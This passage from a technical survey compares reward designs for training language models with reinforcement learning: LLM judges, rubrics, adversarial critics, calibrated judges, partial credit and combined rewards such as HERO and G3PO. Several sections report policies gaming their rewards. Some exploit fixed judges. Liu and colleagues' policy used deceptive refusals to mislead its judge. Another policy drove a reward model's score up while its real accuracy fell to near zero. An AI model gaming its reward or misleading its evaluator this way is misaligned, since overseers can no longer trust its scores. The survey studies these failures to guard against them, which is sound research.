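The judges' ability to catch wrong answers depended more on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model's mistakes included obvious contradictions, while the stronger model's wrong solutions were more often internally consistent. A judge that works well at the start of training may therefore fail later, even if the policy never learns to exploit it, because mistakes become harder to spot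 as the policy improves.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this more directly in *Do Before You Judge* by separating the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't. They tested eleven judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They measured each judge's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The scores were 86% to 91% on questions the judges had answered correctly and 33% to 55% on the rest.

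Much of the gap comes from the mix of correct and wrong answers. When the judge cannot answer a question, the model it is judging usually cannot either, so most of the answers to these questions are wrong. Consider a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are correct, its F1 is 84%. If only 20% are correct, its F1 is 47%, although the judge is no worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. After examining the mix, Lin and colleagues concluded that a model's ability to answer questions is only weakly correlated with its ability to judge answers.

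However, all eleven judges accepted too many answers. The share they accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. This does limited harm when most answers are right, but it does more on a hard task, where most are wrong. Having the judge answer the question first and use its answer as a reference brought the two abilities into closer agreement. But if the judge's answer is wrong, it compares every attempt with a wrong reference.

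A correct reference answer makes judging much easier. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests on mathematics, supplying one raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 points. Yan and colleagues found the same difference when they removed the reference answers from their benchmark. A judge with a reference answer compares the submitted answer against it, so these gains aren't available on problems that nobody has solved.

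Measuring a judge's accuracy on work near the limit of its ability is also expensive. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that uses a few reliable labels to correct many model judgments can reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half. A team using such a judge on its hardest tasks would still need at least half as much expert grading to measure its model's performance as it would without the judge.

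### Rewards for answers that rules can't match

Judges can be imperfect and still produce better policies than the alternatives. Aggarwal and colleagues compared reward models, language-model judges and rules by using each to train Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems. The "hard-to-check" problems had answers that a rule-based program couldn't reliably confirm, such as complicated expressions. They weren't necessarily harder to solve. The researchers then measured average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, where the model scored 35.2% before training:

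| Source of the reward | Reference answer supplied? | Easy-to-check training problems | Hard-to-check training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | No | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained reasoning judge, 32 billion | No | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Rules | Yes | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained reasoning judge, 32 billion | Yes | 40.9% | 43.2% |

The rules worked well on the problems they suited and added almost nothing on the others. The reasoning judge did better on both kinds of problem. Supplying the reference made the trained judge about 10 points more accurate, but the policies trained with and without it were equally good. This fits the calculations for noisy checks, in which a moderate number of random errors slows learning without stopping it.

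The researchers tried other rewards on the hard-to-check problems, again without references. Policies trained with three reward models reached accuracies between 29.8% and 36.1%. Accuracy was 41.9% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, which was prompted but not trained for the role, and 41.3% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, accuracy hardly improved, reaching 35.7%. Gains were smaller on a set of physics problems, where the best policy trained without references improved from 15.6% to 18.8%.

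Training Qwen3-1.7B with its own grades of its attempts raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 38.8%, so a judge doesn't have to be a stronger model than the policy. However, the judge had the advantage of reasoning before it gave a score, while the policy trained without extended reasoning. Further training as a judge barely improved the model's judgments, and the policy trained with this judge reached only 37.8%.

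Training the 32-billion-parameter judge appeared more useful, but only when it learned from Qwen3-1.7B's own attempts, with correctness labels from GPT-OSS-120B. The policy then reached 43.4%, 1.5 points more than with the untrained judge. When the judge learned from other models' attempts, the policy reached 40.4% or 41.1%, less than with the untrained judge. The 1.5-point gain is uncertain because most of it came from one competition, HMMT 2024. Without that competition, the policy averages 45.9% with the trained judge and 45.7% with the untrained one.

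The large gains come from problems that were hard for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy but often manageable for a 32-billion-parameter judge. Most of the judges also could not solve Zhou and colleagues' hard problems. A team with a much stronger judge can expect results more like Aggarwal and colleagues', but it could also use that model to write solutions for the policy to imitate. A team training a frontier model may have no stronger judge to use.

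Aggarwal and colleagues also trained the model on open-ended requests, using Qwen3-1.7B to compare its own responses in pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% for the best reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, its win rate rose from 6.4% to 8.5%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judged the responses on these benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues' policy shows how misleading such verdicts can be. The mathematics results are more trustworthy because final answers were checked against known ones.

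### Rubrics and yes-or-no principles

A rubric makes it harder for a policy to raise its score through irrelevant qualities. Neat comments are less likely to sway a judge checking whether a program "leaves a short last group unchanged" than one asked "Is this a good program?" *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) gives each task its own list of criteria and reports better results than with judges that give a single overall rating.

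Liu and colleagues tested whether rubrics prevent overoptimization. For each request, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric, and Qwen3-14B, without reasoning first, used it to score the responses. The rubrics raised the untrained judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9, and the fine-tuned judge's from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies trained against the fine-tuned judge still exploited it. The judge gave only one overall score, so scoring each criterion separately might still work better.

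*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues) takes its criteria from people's written feedback. It turns comments into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and trains a reward model to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. A user can choose which principles to apply, which an ordinary reward model doesn't allow. The method outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, where it ranked first in September 2025.

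Wang and colleagues then used this reward model to train Qwen3-32B, which matched or exceeded o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three general benchmarks and cost less than 5% as much to run. Part of this evidence comes from Arena-Hard, where a policy can score well by misleading the judge. The principles make it clearer what the reward model is assessing, but its yes-or-no judgments can still be wrong, and a policy can learn to produce answers that the reward model misjudges.

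### Judges that change during training

Because a policy may learn a fixed judge's weaknesses, one option is to keep training the judge too. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic names one likely flaw in each output, and an external tool checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it isn't, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

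For the cipher, a good critic would test attempt B with the string "abcde", whose last group has two letters. A program would encode the string as "bcade" and run B on it. B would return "abced" and fail, so one well-chosen test could replace many.

Wu and colleagues tested this on eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, checking facts against Wikipedia. Training with the critic raised the model's factual precision from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact and 72.3% for a fixed reward model. The critic's method made about 77,000 checks, while checking every fact took 439,000. On programming, training with the critic raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over several benchmarks from 55.1% to 56.6%, while a fixed reward model reached 55.3% and ordinary test-based rewards reached 55.9%.

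The critic needed to keep learning as the policy changed. In the programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted to it. The share stayed above 39% when the critic kept training. In a biography experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the policy trained with a frozen critic had slightly higher precision than the one trained with an updated critic, 82.5% against 81.7%, but only because it wrote less. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy trained with the updated critic stated 21.6.

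The method depends on the external tool. When Wu and colleagues replaced the tool's verdicts with random ones, precision fell below that of the untrained model. The critic reduces the number of checks and directs them to likely mistakes, but it can't replace the checks themselves. The method suits biographies and programs, where a tool can settle a specific claim even if it can't grade the whole work. It would not help with a proof step that no available tool or model can assess.

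### Judges that report their uncertainty

A judge with *calibrated* scores is right about 80% of the time when it gives 0.8. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested such a judge as a reward. Their 26-billion-parameter model reads a problem and an answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct, without writing any text. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, then correct the probability p with a formula:

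reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

They chose a and b to fit 1,024 labelled answers by other models and kept them fixed during training. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge of similar size, calibrated the same way | 75.5% |
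| New judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The new judge matched the answer key without seeing any answers, and the random reward shows that training alone didn't cause the gain. The evidence that this type of judge is better than an ordinary one is weaker, because the 1.3-point difference between them is within the margin of error and each result comes from a single run. Calibration itself could hardly have improved the ranking of attempts, because the formula preserves their order as long as *a* is positive and changes only how far apart their rewards are.

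The judge did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that the model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. For this run, they combined the judge's probability with its estimate of how far each attempt got before its first mistake. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. This difference is also within the margin of error, but the judge-trained policy was less accurate on the training problems too.

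The judge had become overconfident. On average it gave the policy's answers a 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. It accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, so about two in five of the answers it accepted were wrong. The labelled examples had covered a range of difficulty, and the correction didn't carry over to a set where most answers were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this in training.

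GRPO depends on how the judge ranks attempts within a group, and ranking is hardest when only one attempt is correct. During the main run, when exactly one of eight attempts was correct, the new judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge and 12.5% for random ranking. In the other 41% of these groups, a wrong attempt got the largest advantage under the new judge.

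Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign of reward hacking, but their test ran for only 100 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the deceptive refusals became effective only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was also about fifteen times the size of the policy, and their own company built it. They acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a weak policy learning from a strong judge.

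Reading a judge's probability directly takes less compute than having it write an analysis, but scoring 256 answers still took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step. On the hard problems, a step took about 4 minutes with the answer key and 13.5 minutes when the judge was asked about each answer's correctness and its first mistake.

A judge can also assign a high probability to a wrong verdict because it lacks the necessary information. On programs by other models, the new judge was right only 74% of the time when its uncorrected probability was above 0.9. It reads the code without running it, so it can easily miss a case that a test would catch. Correcting its scores with 100 labelled programs reduced the average calibration error from 14 to 9 percentage points. The corrected scores reflect the judge's uncertainty more accurately, but they don't show which of two plausible programs has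 the bug.

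## Partial credit and combined rewards

A team can grade failed attempts with the check itself, for example by rewarding the share of tests an attempt passes, or it can keep the pass/fail verdict and add a learned judge's score. Either way, failed attempts earn different rewards, which GRPO can then compare.

This also means that a failed attempt can earn a very large advantage. Suppose a group of 16 attempts at the cipher contains one copy of program B, which passes seven of the ten tests, and 15 copies of program C, which passes none. If the reward is the share of tests passed, B gets a reward of 0.7 and an advantage of 3.87. A lone correct program would get the same advantage under a pass/fail reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the gap between B's reward and C's. This helps training if programs like B lead towards a correct one, and harms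 it if they don't.

### Starting with partial credit

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested partial credit on problems that their model never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A factory can remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot by that colour, or add a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In the HAS puzzles, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red.

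Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 of them with GRPO, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts per puzzle:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early gains that stop after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of attempts passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then pass/fail | About 450 steps with fewer than 1% of attempts passing, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

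One of the untrained model's failures suggests why partial credit got learning started. Its factory looked for blue-red-red-red only at the start of the tape and rejected the robot at the first wrong colour. That logic gives the right result on every tape that lacks the sequence, so a working factory built this way would pass many tests. Partial credit can therefore teach a model to write valid code in an unfamiliar language and handle the simple cases. After a wrong colour, the trained model's factory instead returned to an earlier stage of the match and kept reading.

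Sun and colleagues don't trace why partial credit then stalled, but the way GRPO calculates advantages may explain it. If one program in a group of 16 passes every test, eight pass 90% of them and seven pass half, rewarding the share of tests passed gives the correct program an advantage of 1.31 and each near miss 0.82. Together, the eight near misses receive five times as much reinforcement as the correct program. Under a pass/fail reward, the correct program gets 3.87 and every other program gets −0.26. Partial credit therefore adds little reinforcement for passing the last few tests, and on HAS those tests probably required the one idea the model lacked.

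The pass/fail stage needed only a few successes. At 768 attempts per step, a pass rate of 0.1% gives about three passes every four steps. The warm-up was meant to raise the rate from practically zero to roughly that level.

Sun and colleagues saw the same sudden rise when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, on HAS. But the warm-up failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put colours at the front of the tape although it can only add them at the end. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no attempt passed every test.

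Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the flat period. Including up to three earlier successes in each new group of attempts at a puzzle made the rise start sooner, but the model then improved more slowly. Showing the model its failed tests partway through an attempt also made the rise start sooner, but training became less stable. Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up if they were closely related to HAS. Practice on matching patterns led to near-complete mastery, while practice on comparing binary numbers, which was about as difficult, left the model's pass rate low. Partial credit is more convenient because it doesn't require finding a related family of tasks.

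### When the model already passes sometimes

Partial credit is much less useful when pass/fail training already works. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, changing only the reward. They used GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives average scores on new problems:

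| Model and method | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The test had only 403 problems, so none of these differences is convincing alone, but partial credit lowered pass@16 by about 2 points in all four comparisons. On the first model with GRPO, partial credit sped up early learning but later lost its lead. A schedule like DELTA's, with partial credit for the first 256 steps and pass/fail afterwards, scored 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as pass/fail throughout.

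One problem shows how partial credit can mislead. The task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid into a huge integer and divided it by each number. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to a correct solution but scored lower because of a logical error. Training on the share of tests passed reinforced the slow program and penalized the one that needed only a small fix.

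Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 problems where no attempt in the group had passed. They used DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with a correct one and classify the failed program as needing a small fix or taking a wrong approach. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure, the highest-scoring program took a wrong approach. On 225 of the 392 problems, the update would have reinforced a program that took a wrong approach while penalizing one that needed a small fix.

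They also took a small training step on each group and found that it hardly made a known correct program more likely. This is weaker evidence against partial credit than it seems, because a single step doesn't reveal what a hundred would achieve, and a problem may have correct solutions that look nothing like that program.

The conflict with DELTA is smaller than it appears. Pass/fail training had no successes to reinforce on HAS, whereas the main model in Li and colleagues' experiment eventually solved about three-quarters of its training problems at least once. Still, 774 hard problems stayed unsolved whether training used pass/fail rewards or partial credit. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on a large mixed collection revisits each hard problem too rarely for a breakthrough, while the HAS puzzles all depended on the same idea, which the model lacked.

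Partial credit might be a better guide if some tests counted more than others. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that counting every test equally biases the reward, and proposes weighting tests by difficulty. But when Li and colleagues tried their own difficulty weights, the scores were 40.4% and 55.3%, no better than with equal weights.

Partial credit can also depend on how an attempt failed. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) trains a model to write programs for planning and scheduling problems. The check runs each program and compares its result with a reference value. The reward varies with the kind of failure. For example, an attempt with no usable code gets −0.1. Training also leaves out attempts that hit a time or length limit, because penalizing them would discourage valid solutions to large problems. This design beat pass/fail rewards by 10.35 points on single attempts and by 4.30 points on pass@8.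 Those gains come from the graded failures and the exclusions together. Rewarding stages such as "contains code" may be safer than rewarding the share of tests passed, because every correct attempt must go through those stages.

### Adding a judge's score to the verdict

A mathematics problem with one final answer has no tests to divide into shares. Some methods instead score each step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed, but those need successes. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose a combined reward called HERO. A rule-based check decides which range an attempt's reward falls in, and a reward model decides where in that range:

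- Fail: r = −α + 2α × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε)
- Pass: r = 1 − β + 2β × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε)

Here, s is the reward model's score, s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among attempts in the group that got the same verdict, and ε prevents division by zero. With α and β at 0.05, failures get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passes get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05.

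Suppose four attempts at a problem all fail:

| Reward model's score | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −1.18 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.52 |

When every attempt in a group fails, HERO's rewards are tiny, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which cancels α, so the advantages are not tiny. The absolute size of the gaps between the reward model's scores doesn't matter either, so scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.05 would produce the same table. If a fifth attempt passes, its advantage is 1.99 and the four failures get between −0.35 and −0.61. The reward model therefore has little influence when a group contains a pass, but it fully determines the advantages when every attempt fails.

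HERO partly compensates by giving more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The paper's formula multiplies the reward by this weight, but the weight would then cancel when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so HERO presumably multiplies the advantage instead.

Tao and colleagues tested HERO on Qwen3-4B-Base, after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. They trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems with answers that a rule could check easily, on 2,000 with answers that it couldn't, or on a mixture. They used similar categories for the tests, with GPT-4o comparing the hard-to-check answers with the reference answers:

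| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fine-tuning only | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| | Rule | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| | Rule | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| | Rule | 56.1% | 58.9% |
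| | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO came first in every comparison. The rule did worst when used to train the model on problems it couldn't check well, and the model's score on the easy-to-check tests ended slightly below where it started. HERO also lost much of its lead on those problems. Even on the hard-to-check tests, training on easy-to-check problems gave a higher score (66.3%) than training on hard-to-check ones (56.5%).

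The checkers' errors help explain these results. Tao and colleagues collected 750 answers to hard-to-check problems. The rule accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With a low threshold for acceptance, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones, so only 67.7% of the answers it accepted were correct. With a higher threshold, it accepted only 18.1% of the wrong answers, but also only 62.4% of the correct ones, fewer than the rule did. HERO relies on the rule's precision to separate passes from failures. A correct answer that the rule rejects still ranks below every accepted one, though the reward model can place it above the other rejected answers.

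The "hard to check" problems may also have been hard to solve. Tao and colleagues generated solutions to a large set of problems and chose this group from the problems whose solutions failed the rule. The rule rejects wrong answers as well as correct ones in awkward formats, so the drop to 47.4% may reflect a shortage of correct attempts as well as false negatives. One row of the table is also suspect, because the reward model's scores on all four easy-to-check benchmarks are identical for hard-to-check and mixed training, which is very unlikely for two separate runs.

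The effects were similar but smaller with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, which started at 33.3% and 27.0%. After training on easy-to-check problems, HERO reached 40.1% and 32.6%, compared with 37.6% and 30.3% for the rule. After training on hard-to-check problems, HERO reached 41.0% and 34.6%, while the rule reached 34.6% and 27.8%, still above this model's starting scores.

### Which part of the combination helps

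Simply adding the two signals in a weighted sum didn't work for Tao and colleagues, who tried giving the rule 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. On the easy-to-check tests, models trained this way scored between 55.9% and 58.7%, about the same as with the rule alone or worse. On one of the hard-to-check tests, they scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the rule alone and 73.2% for HERO.

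Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from grading the failures. When Tao and colleagues graded only the failures and gave every pass the same reward, the model scored 61.4% on the easy-to-check tests and 68.4% on that hard-to-check test. Grading only the passes apparently gave 59.4% and 62.2%. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference, with scores of 62.8% and 71.4%.

It is less clear whether the reward model ranked failures by how close they were to correct. Tao and colleagues found that in the median group with both correct and wrong attempts, it scored a correct attempt above a wrong one 92% of the time. But the rule already separates correct attempts from wrong ones. HERO depends on the order of the wrong attempts, which this measurement doesn't cover. The improved test scores are only indirect evidence that the order was useful.

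When the reward model was used without the rule on hard-to-check problems, its average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to practically zero. The results table lists 79.6% on MATH-500 for the policy trained this way, presumably from a version saved before accuracy fell.

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) combines the signals by rank instead of by range. It puts all correct attempts ahead of all wrong ones and uses a judge of the reasoning steps to order attempts with the same verdict. In a group of G attempts, the one in position k gets this advantage:

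A = 2 − 4(k − 1) / (G − 1)

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this method and compared average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on the verdict alone gave 37.4%, the judge alone 36.4%, weighted sums 36.0% to 39.5%, and G3PO 42.1%. They attribute G3PO's lead to always ranking correct attempts above wrong ones, but their best weighted sum did that too, because it gave the verdict a weight of 0.8 and a judge's score between 0 and 1 a weight of 0.2. G3PO's 2.6-point lead over that sum must come from something else, perhaps from using ranks, or from chance, since each result comes from a single run.

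On hard tasks, G3PO's formula can also reinforce wrong attempts even when the group contains a correct one. If one attempt in eight passes, it gets an advantage of 2, but three of the seven failures also get positive advantages (1.43, 0.86 and 0.29). Under HERO, all seven failures would get negative advantages.

### Soft scores for answers with a known reference

A graded score can also express doubt about whether an answer matches a known reference. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, compared binary and soft versions of two checkers. The binary rule looks for the reference text in the answer, and the soft rule measures how many words the two share. The other checker is a 7-billion-parameter comparison model, which gives either a yes-or-no verdict or its probability that the answer matches. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three reinforcement learning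 algorithms, which produced these ranges of accuracy:

| Checker | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, soft | Other subjects, binary | Other subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 56.5–58.5% | 41.7–46.2% | 24.2–26.3% | 16.6–21.4% |
| Comparison model | 62.0–63.0% | 61.3–62.9% | 27.3–29.1% | 29.0–31.2% |

Before training, the model scored 43.4% on mathematics and 15.0% on the other subjects, which ranged from medicine to law. Rewarding shared words worked much worse than the binary rule, and with one algorithm it left the model worse at mathematics than before training. Su and colleagues suggest that extra words in a correct answer lower its score. Word overlap can also score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "the reaction is exothermic", the answer "exothermic" shares one of four distinct words and scores 0.25, while "the reaction is endothermic" shares three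 of five and scores 0.6.

The comparison model's soft scores made no real difference in mathematics, where the model was probably confident about most matches. In the other subjects, soft scores improved accuracy by 3.9 points with one algorithm and 1.9 with another, but not with the third. Su and colleagues think soft scores suit ambiguous matches because they avoid a firm verdict. When Qwen2.5-72B was the comparison model, soft scores also helped with two algorithms but hurt with the third. Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final tests and supplied the smaller comparison model's training labels, so the comparison models' lead over the rule may be somewhat inflated.

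### How filtering changes a mixture

A team can also use different rewards for different prompts, but the proportions in training may differ from those it chose. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, report an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. They sent 70% of prompts to a learned judge and 30% to automatic checks of mathematics and multiple-choice answers. Training used dynamic sampling, which dropped groups of responses that all received the same reward.

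The filter removed 35% to 49% of the automatic checks' groups because every attempt in them passed or every attempt failed. It removed none of the judge's groups, because the judge had to prefer one attempt in every comparison and so never produced a tie. A source's actual share of training is proportional to its planned share times the fraction of its groups that the filter keeps. The automatic checks' 30 parts therefore shrank to between 15 and 20 while the judge's stayed at 70, and the planned 70:30 mixture became roughly 80:20.

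Replacing the discarded groups also made each step take 2.27 times as long as in a run with the judge alone. Raj and colleagues stopped the run after 30 steps. They missed the problem at first because they monitored only the judge's groups, where it couldn't occur. They call the run a failure because of its speed and altered mixture, not because of a drop in benchmark scores.

Harder tasks would distort the mixture more. If the checked prompts had a success rate of 0.01, only 15% of their groups of 16 would remain, and their planned 30% share would fall to about 6%. Raj and colleagues recommend choosing checked problems with intermediate pass rates, which restores the mixture but excludes the tasks the model does worst.

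In an earlier experiment, Raj and colleagues also limited how much GRPO magnified very small differences in reward, by dividing by at least 0.05 even when the group's standard deviation was lower. In the HERO example, this would reduce the top advantage among the four failures from 1.52 to about 1.1, or to about 0.2 if α were 0.01 instead of 0.05. A team that wants a judge to have little influence in all-fail groups needs a limit like this as well as a narrow range of rewards. Raj and colleagues changed several other settings at the same time, so their results don't show how much the limit helped.

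### When a graded reward changes the goal

The share of tests, HERO and a pass/fail reward all give a correct attempt more than a wrong one, so they would favour the same behaviour if a policy could learn to pass every time. They can rank approaches differently when the policy seldom passes. Suppose one approach to the cipher passes all ten tests in 2% of attempts and none in the rest, while another always passes exactly seven. The first gets a higher average pass/fail reward, because the second never passes all ten, but rewarding the share of tests gives the second an average of 0.7 and the first only 0.02.

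HERO can also favor the safe approach if its reward model scores that approach's failures higher. With α and β at 0.05, the safe approach earns up to 0.05 per attempt. The risky one earns 0.95 when it passes and as little as −0.05 when it fails, which averages −0.03 at a 2% success rate. With these rewards, the risky approach has the higher average only if it passes more than 10% of the time, or 2α in general. GRPO strengthens this bias. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass, and in those groups the update depends only on the reward model's scores.

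A graded reward changes the goal more directly when it measures something the policy can change without doing the task better. Raj and colleagues' judge had no access to the policy's reasoning, so they added a separate reward for the length of that reasoning. When this reward favoured the shortest reasoning in a group, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved. A target length still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit, so the policy gains nothing by shortening reasoning that is already under the limit.

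Training against the judge also led the model to answer in sentences on tasks that call for a short phrase copied from a passage. Its answers contained the correct phrase about as often as before, but its scores fell by 24 to 38 points because the scoring penalizes extra words.

Switching to pass/fail rewards once some attempts pass, as Sun and colleagues did, removes this pressure. HERO and G3PO keep the judge throughout, so the policy can keep learning to raise the judge's score. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long as usual, the judge's average score under G3PO rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and the answers became almost twice as long, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. When the reward was simply the sum of the pass/fail verdict and the judge's score, the judge's score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Ranking correct answers first limited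 the loss of accuracy, but it gives no protection in groups where every attempt fails.

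## Getting first successes on tasks a model never solves

If a model never solves a task, a team can also keep the pass/fail reward and add easier versions of the task, or put part of a solution in the prompt, so that some attempts pass. Getting the model to solve the original task without that help is harder.

### Credit for steps when nothing passes

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the problem with a path-finding puzzle. Several branches, each a chain of numbered nodes, lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections, and the model must write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. Only the correct path earns the reward. The hardest version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of length ten.

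Prakash and Buvanesh tried four ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on this version, which it had never solved. Plain training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. VinePPO gives each step of an attempt its own advantage. Progress rewards also score each step, but with a different model, the *prover*. Best-of-N training rewards the model for passing at least once in N attempts, which should encourage it to vary them. All four stayed at 0%. The two methods that score steps make training about five times slower, so the researchers ran them about five times longer, but this had no effect.

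Bugs in the code are an unlikely explanation, because all four methods worked on puzzles with three branches of length three, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer training steps on these puzzles than the plain method.

The trouble lies in how VinePPO and progress rewards judge a step. VinePPO has the policy finish the attempt three times from just before the step and three times from just after it, then compares the results:

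advantage of a step = pass rate after the step − pass rate before it

If the policy never passes from either before or after a step, the step's advantage is 0 − 0, even if the step is correct. If a good step raises the success rate from 0% to 1%, there is still a 97% chance that all three continuations sampled after it fail, in which case the step gets no credit. Progress rewards have the same weakness when the prover never passes.

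Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried two provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. Between 50% and 60% of the steps got a nonzero advantage. The policy still solved nothing, and it often filled its answers with repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the policy. A step that helps a prover reach the solution may not help a policy that can't continue from it.

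Best-of-N training also made the model output repeated characters, even on five-branch puzzles that a model can learn with plain training. With N at 8, the formula multiplies the penalty for each failure by 7 to 8, and a model that never passes has no successes to balance those penalties. Smaller multipliers and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model stabilized training, but the success rate stayed at zero.

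These results are consistent with the DELTA experiment, in which rewarding the share of tests passed got learning started. That reward comes from running the failed program itself, whereas VinePPO and progress rewards, which appear dense, only redistribute credit for final successes. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't try a comparable reward for the star graph, which might count how many nodes at the start of the path are correct.

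### Adding easier puzzles

Changing the training data worked where changing the method had failed. Prakash and Buvanesh went back to plain training and mixed the hard puzzles with equal numbers of easier ones:

| Puzzles added to Degree-10-Path-10 | Result on Degree-10-Path-10 |
|---|---|
| None | Never solved |
| Degree-5-Path-5 | Solved |
| Degree-2-Path-5 | Never solved |
| Degree-5-Path-2 | Never solved |
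| All three | Solved |

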